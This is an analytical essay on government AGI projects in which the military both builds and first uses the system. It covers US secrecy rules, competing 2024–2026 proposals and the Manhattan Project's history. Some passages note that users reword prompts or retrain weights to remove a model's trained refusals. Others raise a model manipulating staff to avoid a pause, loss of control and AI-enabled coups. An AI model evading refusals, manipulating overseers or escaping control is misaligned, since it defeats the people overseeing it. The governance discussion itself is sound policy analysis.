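# When the Military Is Both Builder and First User of a Government AGI Project

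## Who pays, who builds, who uses, who checks and who commands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some writers, including Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, count only AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. In a government AGI project, a state funds and directs the building of such a system, either in its own facilities or through companies. Most American proposals for such a project are based on national security, including the call for a new Manhattan Project that an advisory commission made to Congress in November 2024. On that reasoning, defence and intelligence agencies would pay for the system, direct its construction and be its first users.

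Proponents have left much of the rest open. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) identified three features that people usually have in mind when they use the term. The US government starts the project, it pools the AI resources of private companies, and spending on computing reaches the share of national income that the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or the Apollo moon programme (0.8%) took at its peak. In today's economy, that would be about $122 billion or $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho deliberately left open how secret the project would be and how far it would rely on private firms. Those two choices matter more than the budget in determining who ends up in control.

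### Five roles

Any large system that a government buys or makes has someone in each of these five roles. An ordinary example is the F-47, a fighter that Boeing is to build for the US Air Force.

| Role | What the holder does | Holder for the F-47 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays for the system and sets its goals | Congress, on the Pentagon's request |
| Builder | Designs and makes it | Boeing |
| First user | Puts it to work before anyone else, and so sets its early uses | The Air Force |
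| Reviewer | Judges whether it is safe and works, and can delay or stop it | A test office inside the Pentagon but outside the Air Force |
| Commander | Can order its use | The President |

(The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

These people do not always want the same thing. Defense News (2026) reported that in January 2026 negotiators in Congress put $3 billion for the F-47 into the year's defence bill, although the Pentagon had asked for nearly $2.6 billion. They also put in $972 million for the Navy's own new fighter, the F/A-XX, against a request of $74 million. The sponsor can therefore overrule the military about what it gets. It can also question the military's plans, and Defense One (2025) reported that lawmakers who were already funding the F-47 wanted the Pentagon to set out the aircraft's projected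 costs and schedule through 2034.

Reviewers are independent when their pay, careers and access do not depend on the builder or the user. By that standard, the Pentagon's test office is independent of Boeing and the Air Force, but less independent of the Secretary of Defense, who oversees both the office and the Air Force.

### Fusion, and three things it is not

Fusion means that one agency, or several agencies under one chain of command, holds two or more of the five roles. Even the fighter program has some fusion, since the Air Force, the test office and the President all belong to one chain. Congress and Boeing are outside it. Congress can cut the money, and Boeing has shareholders, other customers and the right to turn a contract down. Projects therefore differ in how much fusion they have and in which roles they combine. A military AGI project combines the builder and the first user,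 and perhaps the sponsor and the reviewer too.

In ordinary procurement, a private company builds the product, even when the agency buying it writes every specification. Nationalisation changes who owns a company but may leave the other roles unchanged. When Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947, the state became the producer, but the coal still went to households, railways and power stations, and no ministry was the first user.

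A government can also take over the builder's role without owning anything. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, under which the President can compel companies to accept national defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. A President who used it to claim most of the country's AI chips might effectively stop anyone else from training a leading model. She adds that lawyers dispute how far the President's powers under the act extend, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

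China's policy of military-civil fusion has little in common with a project in which the military is both builder and first user. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 to move technology, skilled people and facilities between the armed forces and civilian companies and universities. A Chinese drone maker that sells to the army under the policy is still a separate builder with other customers, though how separate any large Chinese company is from the Communist Party is a different question. The policy does not by itself make the army the builder of the drone or the judge of whether it is safe.

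### How a trained model differs from a weapon

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust over weeks or months of computation until the model performs well. Two properties of that file make the aircraft a poor comparison.

A trained model's weights can be copied in minutes or hours and used for thousands of different tasks. By contrast, workers have to assemble each of the 2,470 F-35 fighters that the Pentagon plans to buy from Lockheed Martin. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, 23 years after development began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). Once a model is trained, the same chips can run many copies of it, so the supply of chips limits the number of copies. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project might gather the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 processors.

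Unlike an F-47 fighter jet, a general model can do many unrelated jobs. The same weights can audit tax returns, translate intercepted calls, draft a speech, write software and plan the movement of fuel. An agency that holds the weights can add a task in an afternoon without a new design, budget line or contractor. Even a single skill can serve opposing purposes, since the ability to find software flaws helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them. The model's first user therefore chooses among uses that nobody listed when the sponsor approved the money.

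The other property is that the builder can train the model to refuse some requests. After the main training, developers give the model many sample requests and reward the answers they prefer, which for some requests means declining. This changes the model's weights, so every copy has the same tendency to refuse. A builder can put a usage restriction, meaning a limit on what a model may be used for, in the contract, in the training, or in both. Boeing has little comparable control over an aircraft's targets once the Air Force has taken delivery. Trained refusals can stop even an authorised person from using a model for the wrong job, whereas locks on weapons are meant to keep the wrong person from using them.

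Users find wordings that get around a model's refusals, and anyone with the weights and some computing power can train many of those refusals away. So when a company runs the model on its own servers and an agency sends in requests, the company decides what the model refuses. An agency that has the weights, or built the model itself, makes that decision instead.

### How secrecy works in the United States

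Presidents have set most of the rules on secrets by executive order. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set the basic scheme still in use, which has three levels based on the harm a leak could be expected to cause: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power may make the original decision to classify something.

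Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. An AI company's research notes on its own commercial products normally do not meet this condition. If the same researchers move to a government AGI project, what they write becomes eligible for classification, because officials may classify scientific and technological matters relating to national security.

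Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare anyone embarrassment, and they should leave it unclassified if they seriously doubt the need. Anyone with authorised access can challenge a classification, and the final appeal goes to a panel of officials from six parts of the executive branch. The President can change the panel's decision. The executive branch therefore settles most disputes about whether it is hiding something improperly.

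To see a classified document, a person needs a finding of eligibility (a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the information for their work. Agencies can restrict access further with compartments, subdivisions of secret information open only to named people, whatever their general clearance. In the intelligence agencies, a control system within a level such as Top Secret may be divided into compartments and sub-compartments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022). Some of these programmes are unacknowledged, meaning only people with access know they exist. In an AGI project run this way, a safety researcher with a Top Secret clearance might be unable to see another team's test results, or to learn that the other team existed.

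The equivalent outside the intelligence agencies is the special access programme. Under Obama's order, only a few senior officials, including the President, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and their principal deputies, can normally create one. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules will not protect it. A small office in the National Archives oversees classification across the government, but an agency head can restrict the office's access to its director and one colleague, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programmes.

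Congress gets limited information about special access programmes. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to notify the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers and wait 30 days before starting one. If the Secretary of Defense judges that certain details in later reports would harm national security, he may give them only to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a research group that follows government secrecy, says eight members may hear about such "waived" programmes and describes the programmes as exempt from the normal notification rules. The statute is a little stricter, since the waiver covers the contents of reports and the 30-day notice still applies.

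The executive branch reports intelligence activities separately, normally to the House and Senate intelligence committees. It can bypass the full committees in urgent or extremely sensitive cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). For covert operations, it may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the two party leaders in each chamber and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. For other sensitive activities, it may by custom tell only the four committee members in that group, known as the "Four Corners" or "Gang of Four". The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that listeners at Gang of Four briefings take no notes and that nobody keeps a written record.

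Members who do learn something may struggle to act on it. A House member is allowed two aides with clearances, but neither can have access to compartmented intelligence. A representative who heard about an AI system inside such a compartment could discuss it with cleared committee staff but with nobody in their own office. Congress has at times demanded more disclosure. A 2022 act requires the head of an intelligence agency to notify Congress before setting up a new controlled access programme, and requires the Director of National Intelligence to brief the relevant committees on each one at least twice a year.

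Secrecy also makes it harder to identify the sponsor. The Pentagon asked for $89.9 billion for classified programmes in its 2025 budget, 10.6% of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Some of that money sits in one agency's accounts while another agency spends it, and the Air Force and Space Force budget alone carried $45.1 billion of these pass-through funds. Secrecy can also partly hide the funding for a fighter. Defense One found $377 million in the defence policy bill of late 2025 under the name "Link Plumeria", a special access programme that earlier reporting had tied to the Navy's new aircraft.

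### Four questions

Governments have combined some of these roles before, when building atomic bombs, submarine reactors, missile defences and surveillance systems. We can compare those cases with each other and with a government AGI project by asking four questions about each.

1. **Which uses come first?** What counts is the first orders, contracts and operations, since a sponsor's stated purpose may differ from what the first user does once the system works.

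2. **What is secret, and from whom?** Keeping a design from a foreign enemy is one thing. Keeping test results from Congress, or from safety staff in the next building, is another, and a single compartment can do all of it.

3. **Who reviews safety, and can they stop the work?** The question is already live for private AI. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system under which AI companies would give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before anyone else. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the order bars officials from using it to make clearance compulsory, so the government can look at a model but cannot hold it back. The group that designs the system includes leaders of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and would be an obvious early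 user of the same models. Hastings-Woodhouse wants something much firmer for a centralised project: a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models.

4. **How far can one executive control the project?** The way to find out is to go through the decisions that matter, such as who gets money, who gets access, who loses a job, what the system refuses to do and when someone uses it, and to count how many the President or a single appointee can make without anyone else's consent.

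## Proposals for a government AGI project, 2024 to 2026

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on what trade with China means for national security. All twelve commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which was sent to Congress on 19 November. The first of the report's ten top recommendations called on lawmakers to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive field, then added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is higher and close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and most of the later argument is about that.

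The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX rating" to items the AI industry needs. The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules under the Defense Production Act that determine which orders a supplier must fill first. Most defence orders carry a DO rating and take priority over commercial ones. DX orders take priority over both, and the Pentagon reserves that rating for the few programmes it considers most urgent. A chipmaker with a DX order from the AGI project would have to fill it before orders from a cloud company, a university or an ordinary weapons programme.

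Congress would sponsor the project and the companies would build it. The commissioners did not say who would use the system first, though the Secretary of Defense's role makes the Pentagon the obvious candidate. They also proposed nobody to review safety. Multiyear contracts would weaken Congress's control, because they are expensive to cancel if lawmakers turn against the project. Axios (2025), which interviewed two commissioners the following February, noted that neither the administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much. An outside regulator was therefore unlikely to review the project's safety either.

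### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a fuller case in June 2024. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone liked it. He thought the open question was whether the project would be competent.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the government to work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without necessarily nationalising them. Cloud companies, AI labs and the government would form a joint venture through defence contracts. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The President would control the project through the national security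 chain of command.

Comparing a merger of all the leading labs to Boeing understates how much the merged company would depend on the government. Boeing competes with Lockheed Martin for Pentagon work and sells airliners around the world. The merged company would have one customer for its main product, and that customer would also control its clearances, its site and much of its chip supply. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, noted that his project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, because private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

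Military uses would come first. He expected superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he wanted the government to begin with defences against superhuman hackers, drone swarms that could destroy the nuclear deterrent, engineered pathogens and other people's rogue AI projects. His list also includes stopping Russia, North Korea and Iran from using their own superintelligence, which is only loosely defensive. Civilian uses would follow, as nuclear power followed the bomb and as Boeing's 707 airliner drew on the bombers the company had built for the military.

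Private companies would get access to the system "once the initial peril has passed". Aschenbrenner gave no test for when that would be and did not say who would decide. The agencies using the system would know most about the peril, but they would lose their exclusive access when the peril ended.

### Reasons for combining the roles

Proponents worry most about theft of the model weights, and Aschenbrenner doubted that any private company could protect them if Chinese intelligence made them its top target. He wanted strict vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave and physical defence of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) and warns that securing a national project would not be easy either. Hastings-Woodhouse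 cites a RAND Corporation study which found that companies may need government help to keep their weights from a determined state.

All of this supports having the government guard the weights, but it is a weaker reason for the government to build the model or use it first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an alternative in which the government helps with security, or requires it, while chief executives and boards stay in charge. Soviet spies also infiltrated the wartime atomic bomb project, even though it was secret and under a single military command.

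Funding is a weaker reason for a government AGI project than it seems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, observe that corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own. A government can, however, force companies to pool chips they would not otherwise share.

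On legitimacy, Aschenbrenner argued that a company's chief executive should not command the most powerful weapon in the world, and that a government with elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders has a far better record of restraint than any AI company's board. To people who fear giving the state this much power, he replied that the American military could already seize the country if it wanted to, and that nobody tries to prevent this by letting companies keep nuclear arsenals. He added that Congress and even the Vice President had not known about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

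One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes weakens this reply. He wrote that a chief executive could carry out a coup without his employees' cooperation because AI would by then have replaced most of them. But AI could also replace soldiers and staff officers, and then the officers who might refuse an illegal order would be a much weaker check. Aschenbrenner conceded that almost nobody had worked out how the checks and balances would function.

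The last reason for a single project is that it could be more cautious. Companies in a race have an incentive to cut corners, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy already allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less careful rival was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it. Barnett and Scher oppose such a project but accept that halting American AI development would be simpler with fewer developers. However, a merger would end only the race among American companies. A project created to beat China would still have a rival, and its leaders would feel the same pressure to hurry.

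There is little public evidence that China runs a project of this kind, so it is unclear how real that rival is. Aschenbrenner only predicted that the Communist Party would probably have launched "a formidable AGI effort" by the time the US government took AGI seriously. The Commission's introduction to its report lists AI, along with batteries and robotics, among the industries that Beijing subsidises heavily, but such subsidies do not show that China has a centralised programme to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that Western observers tend to overestimate Chinese progress. American technology shares fell sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but later analysis suggested that existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. A secret project could still exist, and Barnett and Scher list ways to look for one, such as tracking chips,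 power use and experts who suddenly stop publishing.

### Building in a brake

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance about how to make such a project less dangerous, and arrived at seven features:

1. Rapid reporting of dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, with protection for staff who dissent.
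2. Rules for pausing.
3. A civilian board with binding powers.
4. Internal audit, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. A division that tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises.
6. A programme to develop ways of verifying treaties on AI.
7. Limits on how much research the project hands over to AI.

Her pause rules are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say. The President could also order a halt.

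Even without an alarm, work would stop before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model internally, and before the model gained access to further systems or data. Each time, a supermajority of the board would have to accept the builders' safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Hastings-Woodhouse believes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause and that its leaders should plan for a pause.

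She modelled appointments to her proposed board on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons plants. The President nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department must answer that board's recommendations but may reject them, whereas her board's decisions on training would bind the project.

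She says much less about military aims. She accepts that the purpose would be to reach AGI before America's adversaries, and asks leaders to plan how they would use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, taking away other countries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She admits this may be impossible. The board would be civilian because AGI, like nuclear energy, has many uses outside war, but it would judge only whether a model was technically safe to train or to use in research. Decisions about strategy, such as whether the Pentagon could use a safely trained model to plan an attack on a rival's data centres, would stay with the rest of the government, partly so that the board did not gather too much power.

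Some of her other safeguards weaken if the military is also the builder. She suggests that the division tracking rivals could sit in the Pentagon, provided it is strictly separate from the people building AGI, so that nobody exaggerates Chinese progress to justify going faster. But if the Pentagon also builds AGI, both groups would answer to the same Secretary. She mentions emergency shutdowns or military intervention as responses to an attempted coup within the project, which would help only if the military was not part of the plot. Her report leaves the wider question of concentrated power out of scope.

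### Seven ways to fail

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers expect that superintelligence, if built in the near term, would cause human extinction by default. They describe a "US National Project" because they think the US government may well attempt one, but they advise against it.

In their scenario, the government takes increasingly direct control of American AI development, whether by nationalising companies, starting its own project or forming a partnership. It tries to stop other countries from advancing, and it uses AI systems as researchers to build better AI systems. The probable goal is a decisive strategic advantage, a military lead so large that no other country could resist. They list seven kinds of failure, any one of which would keep the project from its goals:

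1. The American lead is too small, and China overtakes it.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread, for instance through a widely available model that helps terrorists make biological weapons.
3. Rivals respond with sabotage, nuclear threats or war.
4. The technology stalls because chips run short, automated research yields too little or current methods fall short of human-level intelligence.
5. People lose control of the AI, either because controlling it is very hard or because they rushed.
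6. Superintelligence arrives but confers no decisive advantage, perhaps because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
7. Government fails: someone uses AI to seize power, or officials so fear abuse that they never use the system, or the public will not accept the measures that would make the world safe.

Barnett and Scher also rate each path from low to high on four dangers. Private development under light regulation scores high on loss of control and on misuse by malicious actors, and medium on war and on lasting authoritarianism. The national project scores low on misuse but high on the other three. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Taken at face value, they imply that a national project would reduce the danger of misuse, raise the dangers of war and authoritarianism, and leave the danger of losing control unchanged.

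Barnett and Scher suggest that a government set on military advantage should aim at one specific capability instead of building superintelligence and then looking for a use for it. A narrower goal might need less capable AI and so carry less risk of losing control. If the project's leaders found the work too dangerous, Barnett and Scher would have them turn the project into an effort to enforce a worldwide halt. They acknowledge that the people in charge might then have to give up power, and they leave open who would make the decision.

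### The Apollo alternative

Some opponents of a military project still support a national one. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. Their view carries some weight because Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They would spend federal money on AI for schools, health care, public services and cyber defence, as well as on shared data, electricity, safety and research that companies neglect.

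They think a secret military project would damage public trust, and they compare it with nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but was still adopted more slowly because people associated it with bombs. They also doubt that America would win a contest of scale alone, given that China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. They expect the country that applies AI most widely to gain more than the one that invents it.

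The claim that a peaceful framing would lower the risk of conflict is less convincing. The Pentagon could use a civilian programme's model weights for military purposes soon after training ended, and Chinese planners would judge the programme by what its model could do. An Apollo-style programme would still change who used the model first and how much the public knew about it.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Builder | First user | Reviewer | Commander |
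|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Congress | Companies under contract | Not stated; probably the Pentagon | Not stated | Not stated; the President by default |
| Aschenbrenner | Congress | Joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government | Defence and intelligence agencies | No separate body | The President |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | US government | One project under government control | The project's own researchers; later users not stated | Civilian board set up by Congress | The President |
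| Barnett and Scher (scenario) | US government | Nationalised labs, a new agency or a partnership | The project itself, then the military | Left open | US government |
| Chessen and Martell | US government | Companies and researchers with federal support | Schools, health care, businesses, agencies | Federal testing; no named body | Not stated |

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They grant the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat nuclear deterrence, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

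A rival government that shares those assumptions must see an American project as a threat to its existence, so it has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. It might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, betting that Washington would not risk nuclear war by retaliating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

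Secrecy does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China keeps pace and America gains little from the race, but if they cannot, China has more reason to use force. Tight security also tends to gather people and machines in one place, which makes them a better target. Katzke and Futerman argue that hiding the whole effort is implausible because rivals can monitor its power use, supply chains and researchers' movements.

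The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. A system that could overpower every army would be the worst one to lose control of, and the very rapid progress needed for such a lead would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, whoever ran the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans.

Katzke and Futerman then use game theory to argue that states can escape the race. They describe a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers that both hold back but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. With these payoffs, it should hold back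 whenever *p* is greater than 1/9.

The weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government confident that it could control superintelligence and dominate its rivals without a war might put the value at 12. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government might decide to build because it sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not. An agreement helps only if it lowers the 20% far enough, which requires each side to be able to check on the other.

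They think such checks are feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Hastings-Woodhouse is less optimistic. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace of which computations it had run. She wants new monitoring technology, possibly inside the chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

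Hendrycks and colleagues also fear an attack by a rival, but they think the threat of sabotage will stop any great power from bidding for a monopoly. They believe the great powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects, by means ranging from covertly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep it stable, they suggest that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

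Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a national project that aims at dominance, but they still give the Pentagon a large role. They want the armed forces to adopt AI weapons and to integrate AI carefully into command systems. They also want strong security against theft, which is hard to combine with openness to rivals. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be tight enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but loose enough for rival states to follow progress and interfere with it. A military builder that compartmentalized its test results would make this arrangement less stable, because a rival that could not see inside the project might assume the worst.

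### The government as a customer

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the assumption behind all these arguments that AGI would resemble a weapon. It argues that every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet no state project invented electricity or keeps it under guard. Armies also need steel, explosives, computing and the internet, and for most such technologies the government "remains a mere customer".

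On this view, the state needs to control production only when making the product involves a hard step that it can stop others from copying. If AGI is "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of different products, a government can keep its military applications secret and buy the rest. Katzke and Futerman partly agree. They think AGI might spread gradually through the economy and give no country a decisive lead, so they confine their argument to superintelligence.

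Aschenbrenner argues that progress from AGI to superintelligence would be too fast for ordinary purchasing, but nobody can know that in advance. Advanced AI chips are a better candidate for the hard step than the one he offers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to uranium, because whoever controls the supply can limit what others build. But a government can restrict chip sales without owning a model.

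## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a government AGI project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) lists several recent appeals to it, including Energy Secretary Chris Wright's description of the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". In the original project, one Army general, Leslie Groves, directed the building of the bomb, ran security, led the choice of targets and drafted the order to drop it.

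### One general in charge

Civilian scientists ran the early American research on the bomb under Vannevar Bush, head of the wartime science office. Making enough uranium and plutonium would take enormous factories, so Roosevelt handed construction to the Army. In September 1942 the Army put Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge. Within two days he had moved to obtain a site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority rating for his materials, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office. The top wartime rating, AAA, worked much like the DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission wants for AI. Makhijani notes that Groves's project at times used more AAA ratings than all other programmes combined.

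On 23 September, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up a Military Policy Committee to supervise the work. Bush chaired it, with the chemist James Conant as his alternate, and the other members were an admiral and a general. According to the encyclopedia article *Military Policy Committee*, Stimson had proposed seven or nine members, but Groves wanted three because he could keep that many well informed. The committee wrote in an early report, published by the National Security Archive, that it was in charge of developing and making the bombs "and of the plans for their use as a weapon". One small committee therefore had the builder's role and part of the first user's role nearly three years before a bomb was ready.

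Stimson, General George Marshall (the Army Chief of Staff) and Vice President Henry Wallace belonged to a higher group that kept authority over broad policy. They were also running a war, and they relied on Groves's committee for much of what they knew about the bomb. According to minutes that Groves (1943) signed that August, the committee agreed that work should go ahead "full blast" despite gaps in the science, and that a new report should go to the President after Marshall, Stimson and, if he was available, Wallace had cleared it. Aschenbrenner's remark that even the Vice President had not known about the project therefore fits Harry Truman, who replaced Wallace in January 1945, but not Wallace.

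Contractors did much of the building. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, directed by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Army was their only customer for this work, and it decided what their staff could tell one another.

### When the German threat ended

The scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Many were refugees from Europe who knew how good German physics was. Makhijani (1995) found that the planners had considered Japan as a target much earlier than the scientists realised. When the Military Policy Committee discussed the first target on 5 May 1943, most members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. They wanted the bomb to land in deep water in case it failed to explode, and they thought the Japanese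 were less likely than the Germans to learn from a dud.

Makhijani admits that this discussion was speculative, but later decisions were consistent with it. In 1943 the project's head of ordnance chose to carry the bomb in the B-29, which the Army never intended to use in Europe. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan after "mature consideration". Makhijani found no plans for using it on Germany. But Groves later recalled that Roosevelt had told him in December 1944 to be ready to bomb Germany if the war there went on long enough, so the choice of Japan may have been less settled than it appears from the 1943 minutes.

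Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani he was amazed to learn of the 1943 discussion. He had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered.

The project also gathered its own intelligence on Germany's bomb program. In August 1943 the committee agreed to have scientists ready to search Italy for information if the country fell, and a mission code-named Alsos later followed the Allied armies across Europe. By about the end of November 1944, its findings had convinced Groves that Germany had no bomb. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, believes that Groves tried to limit the spread of this news so that the scientists would keep working. Hastings-Woodhouse fears that a builder will exaggerate a rival's progress, but Groves had reason to keep quiet about Germany's lack of a bomb.

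Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left that December. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, he gave the end of the German threat as his reason. He also recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a file of spying allegations against him. Rotblat disproved much of it, but the chief still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving.

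The British may also have wanted Rotblat to leave the project. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves*, reports this as the view of Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown. Groves worried that foreign scientists would take secrets home, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship.

Whatever his own motives for leaving, Rotblat said that most of those who stayed were content to let others decide how to use their work. Among those with doubts, many wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory never worked harder than in the period after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. Nobody in the project had the job of asking whether it should continue once its original reason had gone.

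### From a fleet to a city

Planners in Washington first thought of the bomb as a weapon against military targets such as the fleet at Truk. Malloy argues in *The Rules of Civilized Warfare* that the assumption that it would be used on a city arose at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944, largely from technical concerns about delivering the bomb and making it work. On his account, the builders' engineering choices had narrowed the choice of target before senior officials considered it.

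A Target Committee of officers and scientists began work on 27 April 1945, while Germany was still fighting, and reported to Groves. According to Derry and Ramsey's summary in *Target Committee Recommendations* (1945), the members started with sixteen areas of Japan and looked for important targets in large urban areas. Cities had to be more than three miles across, vulnerable to blast and likely to escape ordinary bombing until August. Tokyo was already "rubble", according to the minutes quoted in Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction* (2015).

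The Target Committee put Kyoto first and Hiroshima second. Members wanted the greatest psychological effect on Japan and a first use spectacular enough for the world to recognise the weapon's importance. The second aim suited the people who had built the bomb as well as those fighting Japan. The *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* lists only officers and scientists at the closing session in Oppenheimer's office on 11 May, with no one from the State Department.

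Stimson set up a separate Interim Committee in May to advise on atomic policy, mostly for after the war. He chaired it, and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, represented Truman. The Navy and the State Department had a member each. Three other members, Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton, had helped to run wartime research, and Groves attended by invitation. On 31 May the members decided against warning Japan and agreed that the best target would be a war plant employing many workers and "closely surrounded by workers' houses", according to notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005).

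This committee was more civilian than Groves's, but it changed little about the plan. Marshall had warned two days earlier of the "opprobrium" that an ill-considered use of the bomb might bring. Ralph Bard, the Navy's member, proposed on 27 June that the United States give Japan a preliminary warning, but neither he nor Marshall prevailed.

Stimson saved Kyoto by refusing to approve it as a target and then getting Truman's support. He argued that destroying the old capital would embitter the Japanese and push them towards the Soviet Union. Nagasaki replaced Kyoto on the target list. Groves still treated Stimson's intervention as "interference" in a 1960s interview quoted in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

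### Two protests from Chicago

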